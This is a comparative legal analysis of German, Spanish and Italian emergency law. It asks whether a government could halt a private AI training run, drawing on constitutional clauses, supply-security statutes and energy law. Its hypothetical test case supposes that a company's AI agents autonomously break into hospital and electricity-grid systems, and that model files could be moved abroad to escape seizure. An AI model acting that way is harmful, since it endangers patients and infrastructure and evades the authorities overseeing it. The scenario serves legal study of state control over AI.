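# Emergency law in Germany, Spain and Italy as a basis for stopping a private industrial or technology project

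## What counts as an emergency in the three constitutions, and the case to be tested

Emergency law lets public authorities act, for a limited time, in ways that ordinary law forbids. It usually applies during wars, insurrections, natural disasters and epidemics. The government gains power, and some of the protections citizens and firms have against it weaken. Germany, Spain and Italy all wrote their present constitutions after a dictatorship, yet they gave their governments very different emergency powers.

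Nobody who drafted those powers had a privately run technology project in mind. To halt one, a government needs a stop order, which here means a binding public order requiring a named firm or class of firms to stop an activity, whatever the order's legal basis. The government may well find that basis in ordinary safety or police law and never declare an emergency, but the constitution comes first because it determines what any order may do to the firm's rights.

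### What makes a situation an emergency

Lawyers use "emergency" more narrowly than politicians do. Valeria Piergigli, in Demuro, Ninatti and colleagues' *Constitutional Crisis, Security and Democratic Resilience* (2026), reserves the term for sudden, serious and temporary situations that nobody foresaw or could foresee, and that call for prompt action to protect interests such as health, public order or the territory of the state. This excludes climate change, cyclical economic trouble and any crisis that has become permanent. Her definition also allows the authorities to act to prevent events that are only probable or possible.

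Marazzita (2021), in *Constitución italiana y estado de emergencia por Covid-19*, defines an extraordinary fact as one that is new and temporary, is not provided for in ordinary law, and harms or endangers legally protected interests. A danger that experts have discussed for years can therefore still qualify if no statute deals with it. Before emergency powers can be used, somebody must also judge that extraordinary means are necessary. Marazzita treats this as a political choice, for which the decision-maker must give reasons that a court can examine. A terrorist attack might justify exceptional powers in one country but not in another where attacks are frequent and ordinary law is sufficient. By the same reasoning, emergency powers against a firm are harder to justify when an inspector could have closed the site under an existing statute.

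### Why the three constitutions differ

Germany's emergency clauses were written in response to Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution of 1919. Under that article, the President could take whatever measures were necessary once public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and temporarily revoke seven basic rights, including property. This gave him nearly all the powers he would have needed to close a factory. According to Paulina Starski's survey of German emergency law, the article was invoked more than 250 times between the wars.

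The Federal Republic did the reverse in May 1968 when, after intense public debate, it added emergency clauses to its constitution, the Parliamentary Council's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949). The drafters split emergencies into types, gave each its own trigger and procedure, and left basic rights almost entirely in force. They also wanted sovereignty. The United States, Britain and France had kept certain powers to protect their troops in West Germany, and those powers were to lapse only when German authorities held equivalent ones.

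*Regelungen zum Staatsnotstand in Deutschland* (2023), a paper by the German federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), lists six types of emergency and notes that no single statute covers them all. Two concern external threats. The state of defence (Verteidigungsfall) applies to an actual or imminent armed attack on federal territory. The state of tension (Spannungsfall) is the stage below it, and the parliament (Bundestag) declares it to make statutes written for defence applicable. The other four concern dangers at home: a threat to the existence or the free democratic order of the Federation or one of its states, a disaster within one state, a disaster across several states, and a particularly serious threat to public security.

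The domestic types of emergency are of little use for a stop order. According to Starski, they change only administrative and police powers and who commands them. They provide no special way of making law, and the only right they allow to be restricted further is freedom of movement. A minister who invoked one could send more police to a factory but would gain no new power to close it. Critics have complained since 1968 that the whole system is too complicated and too narrow to work in a crisis. For a stop order, the narrowness looks like the more serious fault.

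Spain, which adopted its constitution three years after Franco's death, built a ladder. Article 116 of the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Constitución Española* (1978), the official gazette's text, has three rungs:

- The government declares a state of alarm by decree for up to fifteen days, and needs the authorisation of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, to extend it.
- The government declares a state of exception only after Congress has authorised it, for up to thirty days, with one extension of the same length.
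- Congress itself declares a state of siege, by absolute majority and only on the government's proposal, and sets its duration and conditions.

Congress becomes involved earlier in the more serious states of emergency. Nobody may dissolve Congress while any of the three states is in force, and the government and its agents remain liable for what they do.

Under Spain's implementing statute, *Ley Orgánica 4/1981* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1981), the states of alarm, exception and siege all require extraordinary circumstances that make it impossible to maintain normality by ordinary powers. It is harder to determine which state applies. Teruel Lozano (2021) explains in *Emergency Law in Spain* that the legislature sorted the states by cause, with alarm for natural or technological calamities, exception for political crises of public order, and siege for armed insurrection. They can also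 be sorted by severity. The Constitutional Court leaned towards that approach in its 2021 judgment on the pandemic lockdown, which it expressly overruled in November 2024.

Italy's constitution has neither a graded scale of emergencies nor a list of them, because several proposals failed. De Vergottini (2025), in *Mortati e l'indirizzo di governo nelle emergenze*, traces the debate in the Constituent Assembly of 1947. Members agreed easily enough on a clause for international emergencies, which became Article 78. Under it, parliament declares a state of war and gives the government the powers it needs. Members could not agree about emergencies at home. The jurist Costantino Mortati wanted an express state of siege with limits and guarantees. He argued that leaving it out would not prevent one, since Italy's nineteenth-century constitution had not mentioned a state of siege and governments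 had imposed one anyway. Others wanted an outright ban. Mortati then offered an amendment that would have allowed exceptional rule only against insurrections aimed at setting up a dictatorship. The Assembly's drafters rejected it, but they did not adopt the ban either. In October 1947 a last draft, by a member named Crispo, would have let the authorities limit or suspend liberties in war or under siege, subject to immediate review by parliament. It became part of the debate on government decrees and never came to a vote. The memory of Fascism, and of what had become of Article 48 in Germany, counted against every version.

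That left Article 77. In extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency, the government may issue a decree-law, which has the force of statute. The government must present it to parliament the same day, and it lapses unless parliament converts it into law within sixty days. Marazzita calls this the general emergency power of the Italian system because it covers nearly every crisis other than war. Mortati went on to argue that necessity can itself be a source of law when the survival of the constitution is at stake. That argument is a weak basis for a stop order, because his theory dealt with political subversion and De Vergottini concedes that in practice one can tell a legitimate plea of necessity from an illegitimate one only afterwards.

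### What an order may do to a firm's rights

Stopping a private project most directly affects freedom of enterprise, the constitutional right to start and run a business. The strength of this right varies among the three countries. In Germany it rests mainly on occupational freedom (Article 12) and property (Article 14), which also protect domestic companies. Spain recognises it by name in Article 38. Under Article 41 of the Italian Constitution, private economic initiative is free, but the right itself excludes activity that damages health, safety or human dignity.

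A limitation restricts a right but leaves the right and its guarantees in force. If the authorities cap a steelworks at half its output, the owner keeps the right to run it and can ask a court whether a cap that low was necessary.

Suspension goes further than limitation. In Spain it means that a right formally and temporarily loses its effect, which is possible only under a state of exception or siege. During a state of exception, for example, the government could suspend the right to strike at a refinery, and the workers could not invoke that right until the suspension ended. The rights that can be suspended are listed in Article 55 and include strike, assembly, movement and the inviolability of the home, but not property or freedom of enterprise. So even under a state of siege, a Spanish government can only limit a company's right to do business, and the company keeps its guarantees. The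 Constitutional Court has changed its mind about exactly where limitation ends and suspension begins. Germany's Basic Law, in deliberate contrast to the Weimar Constitution, has no general power of suspension.

Any restriction also needs a basis in statute. A minister cannot lawfully order a cement works to shut its kiln unless a statute confers that power. In Germany, the Parliamentary Council's text allows the practice of an occupation to be regulated "by or pursuant to a law". Parliament need not have foreseen the particular case, provided it authorised somebody to act on dangers of that kind. In Spain, Article 53 requires a statute that respects the essential content of the right. Italy's lack of an emergency clause matters less here, because the government can immediately create its own legal basis by issuing a decree-law, which has the force of statute. A German government facing a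 domestic danger has no comparable power.

Proportionality requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for a legitimate aim. If one unit of a chemical plant leaks, closing that unit will usually be proportionate, but closing the entire site will not be if closing the unit would have stopped the leak.

A company that develops technology may also be able to invoke freedom of research. Article 5 of the Basic Law protects this freedom and has no clause allowing statutes to restrict it. Article 20 of the Spanish constitution protects scientific and technical creation, in a paragraph that is not on the list of rights that can be suspended. It is open to dispute whether commercial product development counts as research in this sense, but a well-advised firm would make the argument.

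### Four questions for every power

Each power that a government might use against a project has to answer the same four questions.

1. What facts open it? Some powers require an armed attack, others a concrete danger or merely urgency, and the government must be able to prove the facts it relies on.
2. Who decides? Marazzita separates powers that a body opens for itself from powers that another body must open for it. Italy's decree-law and Spain's state of alarm belong to the first kind, with parliament checking afterwards. Germany's state of tension belongs to the second, because the government can do nothing under it until the Bundestag has voted.
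3. What may be ordered? An exceptional measure may reach only the place and the cases that the emergency touches. An order issued because of one project cannot quietly cover the whole industry.
4. When does it end? The manner of ending counts as much as the date. An Italian decree-law that parliament fails to convert loses its effect from the beginning, as though it had never existed, and a firm that obeyed it for sixty days will want to know who pays. Parliament may settle that by statute, but need not.

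### The test case

The hypothetical test case is set in each of the three countries in turn. A private company is training a large artificial intelligence model in a rented data centre that draws 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 250,000 German households use. Training is the long computation that sets the model's internal numbers. It produces a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run. The case has three versions.

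- Version A: the company's AI agents, programs that use the model to act on other computers without step-by-step instruction, are already breaking into the systems of hospitals and the electricity grid.
- Version B: outside evaluators warn that the model will be capable of causing mass harm once training ends. Nothing has happened yet.
- Version C: a foreign state is using the site in support of an armed attack on the country.

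"Stop" here covers four acts, which affect different parties. The company can stop computing within minutes of receiving an order, but it can resume just as quickly. An order to cut the power binds the data centre's owner or the grid operator, either of which may have done nothing wrong. It may also shut down other tenants' machines, and it fails if it overlooks the backup generators. Sealing the premises requires officials to enter, and it also deprives the landlord of the building's use. Securing the model files is the most difficult, because they can be sent abroad over a network before officials arrive to seal the room, and because an order that lets the state keep them permanently begins to resemble expropriation, which requires compensation in Germany and Spain.

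The versions also differ in how much of this they require. In version B, halting computation removes the danger for as long as the halt lasts, provided the unfinished files stay where they are. In version A, a halt may achieve little, because the agents can be running on machines elsewhere, and an order confined to the training run would not stop the break-ins. In version C, the government will want to get the building and the files out of foreign hands before it deals with the computation.

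## Germany: declaring a state of tension or defence

The 1968 amendment provides four routes to emergency powers against threats from abroad, and three of them need a vote in the Bundestag first. *Das Notstandsrecht im Lichte des Krieges in der Ukraine* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2023) reports that the Bundestag had never used any of those three. There are no precedents or court judgments, so a government lawyer has to work from the text, the parliamentary papers of 1968 and commentaries that often disagree.

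| Route | What must be true | Who decides | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of defence (Article 115a) | An armed attack on federal territory, under way or imminent | Bundestag, by two-thirds of votes cast and at least a majority of its members, with a majority in the Bundesrat | Bundestag with the Bundesrat's consent |
| State of tension (Article 80a(1)) | A serious international conflict that makes such an attack considerably likely | Bundestag, by two-thirds of votes cast | Bundestag |
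| Consent to single statutes (Article 80a(1)) | A comparable conflict, possibly a milder one | Bundestag, by a majority of votes cast (two-thirds for certain rules on compulsory work) | Bundestag |
| Alliance route (Article 80a(3)) | A resolution by an alliance body, in practice NATO's council | Federal cabinet | Bundestag, by a majority of its members |

### The state of defence

Only the federal cabinet, not the Bundestag or the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments), can apply for a state of defence. Commentators read the trigger more narrowly than its wording suggests. They require an attack serious enough to endanger the existence of the state and, if the attack has not yet happened, a probability bordering on certainty that it will.

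If the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum, a Joint Committee can make the declaration, by the same majorities of its own members. *Funktionsweise des Parlaments in Kriegszeiten* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025) gives the committee's size as 48, with 32 Bundestag members allocated in proportion to the strength of the parliamentary groups and one Bundesrat member for each of the 16 states. Federal ministers may not sit on it. During a state of defence, the committee can also legislate once it finds by a two-thirds majority that the Bundestag cannot function. It cannot amend the constitution, and its statutes lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends.

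Some of the resulting powers would help the federal government stop a project. Under Article 115f it can instruct the state governments and, if it thinks the matter urgent, their authorities directly. Those authorities issue most plant closure orders in peacetime, so a federal minister could make a reluctant state issue one within hours. The minister would make the decision, but the authority would still be using its own powers, so the closure would need the same statutory basis as before.

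Parliament could create a new legal basis for stopping a project. Article 115c extends the Federation's legislative power to fields that normally belong to the states, and under Article 115d the two houses debate urgent government bills together. The gain in speed is modest. Starski, in *Germany*, points out that the two houses could move just as fast in peacetime by using their ordinary procedure skilfully, and that Article 115d mainly allows the government to impose that pace. If the Federation has legislative power over the subject, parliament could therefore pass a statute against a dangerous project quickly without declaring any emergency.

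Article 115c also permits a statute that sets only provisional compensation for expropriation, which would matter if the state meant to keep the model files. Authorities may apply such a statute before the state of defence begins, but only to prepare for carrying it out.

The firm can still go to the Federal Constitutional Court during a state of defence, because Article 115g protects the court's position and work. The Basic Law sets no time limit on the state of defence, but the Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can end it at any time and must do so without delay once the conditions for it no longer exist.

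### Tension, consent and the alliance route

The Basic Law does not define the state of tension. The jurist Klaus Stern thought that nobody could define the necessary degree of threat and that parliament could only decide it. The required two-thirds vote partly compensates for this vagueness. Commentators expect the Constitutional Court to respect the Bundestag's forecast and afterwards check only for abuse.

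But Parliament's discretion is limited. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages wrote in 2023 that a latent danger like that of the Cold War would not justify a declaration. Sending German combat troops to Ukraine probably would, and so would a Russian attack on a NATO member that led the alliance to invoke its mutual-defence clause.

Declaring a state of tension would not be a sensible way to halt one data centre, because it makes a whole set of statutes usable at once. Conscription, for example, which Germany suspended in 2011, would resume automatically.

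Consent to the use of individual statutes suits a stop order better. The Bundestag could, by a simple majority, activate only the statute that the government needs. Most of the statutes it could activate this way are supply-security laws, which let the government direct goods, services, transport and labour.

Commentators disagree about how serious the situation has to be. Older ones required the same danger as for a state of tension, while most newer ones accept a milder conflict and low certainty that an attack will follow. They also disagree about whether the Bundestag could release all the statutes one by one, and so get the effect of a state of tension without the two-thirds vote. But nearly all assume a conflict with a foreign power.

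The alliance route does not require a Bundestag vote at the outset. NATO's council must pass a resolution, and the German cabinet must separately decide to apply the locked statutes on that basis. The council invoked the mutual-defence clause for the first time on 2 October 2001, after the attacks on the United States, but Germany did not unlock any statutes. The government also cannot use this route for the most intrusive rules, such as those that restrict basic rights. The scope of that exception is unclear. If it covers every restriction of a basic right, the government could not use this route to issue a stop order, because such an order restricts occupational freedom.

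### Emergencies and disasters at home

Under Article 91, a state can call in police from other states and the Federation to counter a danger to the existence or free democratic order of the state or the Federation. If the state is unwilling or unable to act, the federal government can take command of its police, though the Bundesrat can end this at any time. If the police are not enough, the federal government can deploy soldiers under Article 87a(4), but only to protect civilian property and to fight organised insurgents who carry military weapons. Either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can end the deployment.

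Article 35 covers help after natural disasters and especially serious accidents. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages give floods, air crashes and terrorist attacks as examples. The affected state can ask for police, specialist staff and troops. If the disaster affects more than one state, the federal government can order other states to lend police and can send in federal police and soldiers itself.

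If AI agents disabled hospitals in several states, a court might well accept that as an especially serious accident. Soldiers could then bring generators, move patients and help the police cordon off the data centre where the agents ran. But the police would need a power from another statute to go inside and stop the machines.

One sentence in Article 91 comes closer to a power over the firm. If the danger extends beyond one state, the federal government may give state governments the instructions needed to fight it effectively. Unlike the matching sentence in Article 35, this one does not limit the instructions to lending police. A federal minister could therefore argue that the federal government may instruct a state to close a site under the state's own police law. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only when the danger threatens the existence or the democratic order of the Federation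 or a state, which very few industrial or software failures would do.

### Why the government got no power to rule by decree

An earlier draft of these clauses would have given a minister a stronger basis for closing a factory. Hillgruber (2021) traces the drafts in *Die Notstandsverfassung von 1968*. The first, by interior minister Gerhard Schröder in 1960, would have let the cabinet issue decrees with the force of statute once the Bundestag had declared an emergency. Those decrees could have restricted several basic rights, including occupational freedom, beyond the usual limits. Every parliamentary group rejected the plan, chiefly because it sidelined parliament.

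A second draft, in 1962, kept the government's power to issue decrees in urgent cases and added a small emergency parliament. The Bundestag's legal committee discussed it in 38 sittings, but in 1965, with an election coming, the Social Democrats (SPD) withheld the votes it needed. The third government draft dropped the decree power. The Bundestag passed the amendment on 30 May 1968.

Carl Otto Lenz, a Christian Democrat, presented the government's case on behalf of the legal committee. His speech, *In Support of the Emergency Laws* (Lenz 1968), argued that defeating the bill would not prevent emergency measures, but would leave them without a legal foundation and with nobody knowing in advance what they would be. The Allies would also keep their right to take over supreme authority. Lenz answered the complaint of haste by pointing out that committees had held 45 hours of public hearings.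 He also promised, most importantly for a firm facing closure, that limits on movement, occupation and property would remain "outside the scope of unilateral action by the federal government".

The Free Democrats (FDP), the only opposition party in the Bundestag, accepted the need for some emergency law. They had voted for the 1965 draft, and in 1968 they had a rival bill before parliament. Its title limited it to protecting the rule of law in the event of defence, whereas the government's bill also covered domestic unrest and disasters.

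The trade unions feared that a government could declare an emergency and then conscript strikers for work. To reassure them, parliament added a sentence to Article 9 that forbids using the emergency powers against strikes over working and economic conditions.

The student movement and its allies wanted no emergency clauses. Thousands marched on Bonn on 11 May 1968, and some opponents compared the bill to the Enabling Act of 1933, which had let Hitler's government legislate without parliament. Jürgen Seifert made a more careful criticism. He called the emergency laws enabling acts with a time fuse, because they granted powers at once but left open when somebody would use them. The critics also had grounds for suspicion, since in 1966 East Germany had published emergency decrees that the West German interior ministry had drafted in secret, and the government had refused to release all of them.

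Hillgruber credits parliament, above all the SPD, with the final text and calls the protesters' contribution purely destructive. Ulrich K. Preuß, a protester who became a professor of constitutional law, later judged the laws "relatively harmless" but thought the protests had helped make them so. Hillgruber's evidence suggests that parliament was responsible for the big changes, because deputies had already rejected rule by decree in 1960, years before the marches. Outside pressure did have some effect, as the sentence on strikes shows.

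Bayer (1968) argued in *Notstandsverfassung und Rechtsvergleichung* that Germany's emergency amendment restricted the executive so tightly that it could cope only with emergencies short of catastrophe. He suggested that in extreme danger German authorities might fall back on unwritten emergency law, as those of Belgium and Norway could. Stern later argued for something similar, but Starski reports that neither courts nor scholars have accepted it. A minister who closed a data centre on grounds of necessity alone would have no statute and very little scholarship to cite.

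### Cyberattacks, and software with no state behind it

No German court has decided whether a cyberattack is grounds for using any of these routes. Article 115a requires armed force (Waffengewalt). The argument for including malicious code is that its effects can be as severe. Opening a dam's gates by remote control can drown as many people as bombing the dam, and it would be strange if the country could defend itself fully only against the bombing. The ordinary meaning of Waffengewalt and the drafters' preference for narrow triggers weigh against this reading.

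Even if the argument from effects succeeds, the attack must still endanger the existence of the state. A ransomware attack on one hospital falls far short of that threshold, but a nationwide blackout caused by a foreign military and lasting weeks might meet it.

The state of tension is easier to declare than the state of defence because it depends on whether an armed attack is likely. Hostile intrusions can be evidence that one is likely even if none of them amounts to armed force. If a foreign army's hackers were mapping the control systems of German ports while its troops gathered on a NATO border, the Bundestag could treat both as signs of the same conflict.

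Software with no state behind it almost certainly cannot justify a state of defence. In version A of the test case, the agents belong to a private company and may be running on machines in Germany. They may do enormous harm, but nobody is attacking federal territory with armed force.

A private industrial or technology project probably cannot justify a state of tension either. The prevailing view treats tension as the stage before a state of defence, which ties it to conflict between states. Starski notes a continuing debate about whether to loosen that tie because of newer dangers. The commentator Otto Depenheuer would also apply Article 80a to internal emergencies, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages describe as a dissenting view. On his reading, the Bundestag could allow a statute to be used against runaway software by simple majority.

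Basing an order on that would be risky. Judicial restraint would not help much either, because what judges defer to is parliament's forecast of an armed attack. If the Bundestag had made no such forecast, they would have nothing to defer to, and the company could argue that parliament had used a defence power for another purpose.

### Drones, sabotage and the two-thirds vote

In the autumn of 2025 Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat member of the Bundestag, called for a declaration of tension because of drones over German territory. Such a declaration was attractive because Article 87a(3) lets the armed forces protect civilian sites during a state of tension or defence, and the police were visibly struggling to deal with the drones. *Drohnen, Cyberangriffe und die Grenzen der Verfassung*, an article from the reservists' association (Reservistenverband), reports that a drone over the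 runway stopped all traffic at Berlin's airport for almost two hours one Friday evening that November, and that nobody traced the pilot.

The danger became more serious in the summer of 2026, when somebody tried and failed to attack Leipzig/Halle airport with an explosive drone. Volmer (2026), in *Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?*, reported an argument over whether the army should take charge of drone defence. One expert warned that drones guided by fibre-optic cable would overwhelm the police.

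Much of the response stayed within ordinary legislation. In September the Greens asked for a bill with uniform federal rules against drones (Deutscher Bundestag, *Grüne wollen bundeseinheitliche Regelungen zur Drohnenabwehr*, 2026). When the Bundestag debated sabotage in October, the governing Christian Democrats and SPD named Moscow as the greatest danger and defended their reform of the intelligence services (Danielmeier, *Bundestag diskutiert Sabotage*, 2026). Under that reform, the services' new powers would change if one of the emergencies defined in the constitution occurred. Frau and Näther (*Nicht genug und doch zu viel*, 2026) object that the reform bill does not join intelligence law and the emergency constitution in a sensible way.

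Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung*, opposes a wider reading of "defence" and a constitutional amendment. She considers the existing law good enough as long as police and army train together for such crises. Her objection would apply more strongly to a private computing project, which is further from military defence than an explosive drone is. Kiesewetter's proposal would not have helped much with a stop order, because under Article 87a(3) soldiers could guard a data centre but could not order its owner to shut it down.

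Graf von Kielmansegg (2026), in *Der Verteidigungsfall und sein Vorhof*, warns that the parties at the political fringes could now block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. He finds that constitutional law has no settled answer to this, and mentions banning a party as one possible element of a solution. In the 2025 election, the far-right AfD and the Left party together won 216 of the Bundestag's 630 seats, just over a third. If every member voted and both parties opposed a declaration of tension, it would fail, even during a real crisis. The two parties could not block consent to a single statute, because that needs only a simple majority and the governing parties won 328 seats.

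## Germany: using the supply-security statutes to control production

If the Bundestag consented to the use of a single statute against an industrial firm, the obvious choice would be the Economic Security Act (Wirtschaftssicherstellungsgesetz) of 1965, which covers most of industry. The Act probably does not let the government close one data centre, even though the Bavarian employers' association vbw warns its members in *Die Rolle der Wirtschaft im Verteidigungsfall* (2026) that the defence statutes could, in an extreme case, let the state put the whole economy under central planning. The reason is that the Act lets the government interfere with production only to secure supplies.

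### The Economic Security Act, clause by clause

The Act imposes few obligations directly. It authorises the federal government to issue regulations, and officials then give firms orders under those regulations. The government's original bill, printed as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Sicherstellung von Leistungen* (1963), introduced this structure. The main implementing regulation, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2004), contains the detailed rules.

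The Act is meant to secure the goods and services needed for defence, especially for the civilian population and the armed forces. The bill allowed regulations on making, processing, storing, allocating and using industrial goods, and on the use of machinery, electricity, repairs and building work. According to vbw, the current Act lets the government decide which goods a firm makes, how much raw material and energy it receives, and what it must keep in stock.

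The government may use these statutes only if the supply of something is in danger and market measures cannot remove that danger in time or at reasonable cost. Even then, it may do only what is indispensable and must interfere with business freedom as little as possible.

The 2004 regulation has been in force for 22 years, but nobody can apply it until one of the routes in Article 80a is open and the economics ministry has then issued a second regulation that determines whether and how far the first one applies. A Bundestag vote alone would therefore not affect a firm.

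Unlike the 2004 regulation, the 1963 bill also had a peacetime procedure. In a supply crisis with no military cause, the government could have issued regulations on vital goods for up to two months without the Bundesrat's consent.

It has no expiry date either. Once activated, it can be used for as long as the legal basis for activating it lasts, though the authorities must lift any measure if the Bundestag demands it. The bill would have ended most regulations after six months unless the Bundesrat had agreed to them, with an exception for war and urgent preparations for war.

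Officials would have four main tools under the 2004 regulation:

- **Priority contracts.** An authorised buyer, such as the army or a waterworks, can declare its contract urgent. The firm must then perform it before any other contract that needs the same goods or machines. It is not liable to the customers it keeps waiting, and the buyer pays the extra cost.
- **A short standstill.** A firm that receives a priority offer must not sell or use up the goods in question. If it refuses the offer, the standstill ends after four working days, unless the authority extends it until it has decided whether to compel the firm.
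- **Individual orders.** The authority can oblige a firm to make or deliver goods, to carry out repairs, or to use its machinery in a certain way or hand it over. It can also order the firm to refrain from such acts.
- **Rationing.** The ministry can limit the delivery, purchase or use of a type of goods by time or quantity. Firms then need a permit, a coupon or a prior order to handle them.

District authorities issue the individual orders, so the official who signs one may work in a rural county office. The official must make the order enforceable immediately, so the firm has to obey it even if it challenges the order in court. A breach, even a negligent one, is a crime or, in less serious cases, an administrative offence.

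The regulation fits a data centre badly. It covers goods, repair and building work, and means of production. Training a model is neither a good nor a repair, though the servers might count as means of production. No court has had to decide the question, because the Bundestag has never authorised the use of the regulation.

### Securing supply and forbidding an activity

Some bans are clearly possible, because the text lets authorities order a firm not to do something. This power is deliberate. Another supply regulation, on the Bundesministerium der Justiz's federal law portal, lets authorities require a firm to use its plant for particular products or to stop doing so. If military hospitals were short of processors, a district authority could forbid a distributor to deliver 5,000 of them to an AI company.

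The regulation permits measures only to secure supply, so the legality of a ban depends on its purpose. The order to the distributor keeps the processors available for somebody who needs them, whereas an order to leave the same processors idle in a locked room would not supply anyone.

The Act's "purposes of defence" clause is about the supplies that defence needs, not defence in general, so it does not support stopping a dangerous project on the ground that this defends the country. The Act also covers preventing a danger to supply, which gives a government lawyer a better argument. If a company's AI agents were breaking into the systems that run food warehouses, halting them would protect the food supply. But the lawyer could make this argument only once Article 80a had been triggered, which almost certainly requires a conflict with a foreign power.

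The drafting history also counts against a general power to close firms. The 1963 bill expressly covered the "administration, relocation and closure" of industrial businesses. In the Act that parliament passed in 1965, the matching item mentioned only their temporary administration. By contrast, vbw still lists the temporary closure of banks and stock exchanges, which the bill also allowed, among the Act's powers. A court would probably conclude that parliament had considered a power to close factories and decided against it, although parliament may have thought that the Act's powers over machinery and manufacture already allowed closures.

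So the Act could support an order that puts the data centre to another use and stops the training only as a side effect. If the army needed computing capacity for its supply lines, an authority might require the owner to provide servers, assuming they count as means of production. The need would have to be real, and the authority could require no more servers than the army needed. If a tenth of the servers were enough, the company could go on training with the rest.

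Federal guidelines on defence planning, which vbw quotes, express doubt even about redirecting production. Firms usually need long lead times to switch, and officials are not equipped to run businesses. Halting a computation would be far easier, but parliament did not design the Act for that.

### The related statutes, and which of them work in peacetime

Broadly, the Economic Security Act takes effect once the Bundestag declares a state of tension or defence, but vbw's overview shows that several of the other supply-security statutes can apply earlier. *Gesellschaft im Ernstfall* (APuZ, 2026), published by the federal agency for civic education, does not make this distinction and describes the statutes as taking effect once the Bundestag makes that declaration.

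| Statute | What the government can direct | Use in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Act | Industrial goods, machinery, repairs, banking | No, unless the Bundestag consents or the alliance route is open |
| Transport Security Act (Verkehrssicherstellungsgesetz) | Upkeep of railways and roads, reserves of vehicles | For defence purposes only; vbw sees no express link to a declaration |
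| Transport Services Act (Verkehrsleistungsgesetz) | Carriage of goods and people, use of vehicles | Yes, once the transport ministry or the government finds it necessary |
| Labour Security Act (Arbeitssicherstellungsgesetz) | Compulsory work in vital services, limits on resigning | Generally no |
| Food Security Act (Ernährungssicherstellungs- und -vorsorgegesetz) | Production, sale and rationing of food | Yes, once the government finds a supply crisis, for example after a disaster or sabotage |
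| Telecommunications Act (Telekommunikationsgesetz), sections 184 to 190 | Priority for hospitals, authorities and other essential users | Yes, in serious disruptions |
| Federal Requisitioning Act (Bundesleistungsgesetz) | Use of buildings and land, use or ownership of movable things, services | Yes, against certain grave dangers |
| Energy Security Act (Energiesicherungsgesetz) | Production, distribution and use of energy | Yes, when supply is in immediate danger or disrupted |

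Most of these statutes would have little effect on an AI company. Under the telecommunications rules, an operator may have to put a hospital's traffic ahead of the company's, which slows the company's connection but does not cut it. Under the labour statute, the employment agency could assign the data centre's technicians to a waterworks during a state of tension, and the machines might stop for lack of staff. But the agency would first have to look for volunteers and then turn to people without jobs, and it could not choose the technicians just to deprive the data centre of staff.

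The Federal Requisitioning Act comes closer to giving authorities power over a site in peacetime. They can demand the use of a building, and the use or ownership of movable property such as servers, even without a declared emergency. According to vbw, a looming danger to the existence or free democratic order of the state, or a comparable threat, is enough.

Every requisition must meet a need that the authority cannot reasonably meet in another way. Investigators have such a need if they require the servers to trace where a company's agents have gone, but an authority that only wants to keep the servers from the company will find it much harder to argue that it has one. The authority must also involve the chamber of industry and commerce before it requisitions anything from a company, and the model files may be abroad by the time the chamber replies.

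### Who can cut off a large electricity consumer

The German government has used the Energy Security Act (*Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1974) in peacetime, for example to place Rosneft's German subsidiaries under trusteeship in 2022. The trusteeship power covers only energy companies that run critical infrastructure, but the Act's rules on electricity use can apply to any consumer.

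These energy controls date from the oil crisis. The 1973 bill before the Bundestag covered the purchase and use of electricity as well as oil, but only if the market could not fix the shortage in time. The current Act also lets the authorities order consumers to save energy.

Disconnecting a data centre would normally take four steps.

1. The network operators act first, under ordinary energy law. They reroute power and pay power stations and large customers to adjust. If that fails, they can reduce consumption themselves to keep the grid stable.
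2. The federal government formally finds that the energy supply is in immediate danger or disrupted, and that market measures will not put it right.
3. Officials called load distributors (Lastverteiler) then decide who receives how much electricity. The states provide them, and for problems that cross state borders the federal network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur) takes the role. Under a 1982 regulation they can exclude a consumer from supply altogether if the vital needs of others require it.
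4. The grid operator disconnects the site. An objection by the company does not suspend the order, as section 5 of the Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's edition, makes clear.

The law has no fixed list of industries to cut off first. The load distributor must decide on the basis of vital needs and proportionality, and on both criteria a training run would have a weaker claim to electricity than a hospital or a waterworks. A single large consumer is also convenient to disconnect, and switching off the data centre in the test case would not cut power to households. But it would save only about 0.2 per cent of Germany's average demand, so the case for it is stronger in a local shortage than in a national one.

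Section 30 of the Act applies before a crisis has begun. A paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2022) gives a threatened fuel shortage as one example of when it applies, and energy-saving rules as one possible response. The government used the section that year to ban heating private swimming pools with gas or grid electricity. German energy law can therefore be used to forbid an activity. In this case the reason was that the activity used scarce energy, and pool owners with solar panels could still heat their pools.

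### Disconnecting a data centre for another reason

German administrative law requires an authority to use its discretion for the purpose that the statute granting it was meant to serve. For the Energy Security Act, that purpose is to meet vital energy needs. In a report printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the committee that examined the 1973 bill explained that the government should be able to take whatever measures the extent of the disruption required. The size of the shortage therefore limits what the government may do, and the government cannot use the Act at all if supply is not in danger.

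This rules out the simplest plan. In version B of the test case, the warning concerns the model, and the grid is working normally. The government could not truthfully find that the energy supply was in danger, and any disconnection based on that finding would be unlawful. The danger from the model might be real, but the Act does not cover that kind of danger.

A real shortage makes the case harder to judge, because officials may have two motives. If the load distributor cuts off every consumer above 50 megawatts that serves no vital need, the data centre has little ground to object, even if a minister privately welcomes the result. But the distributor needs a reason related to electricity if it cuts off the data centre and not similar consumers.

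The details of the order may reveal the government's real aim. If the order also forbids the company to run its diesel generators, that ban saves no grid electricity for anyone else, and unless diesel is scarce too, a court could reasonably infer that the government wanted to stop the training. The government would also have to reconnect the site once the shortage ended, however dangerous the model had become.

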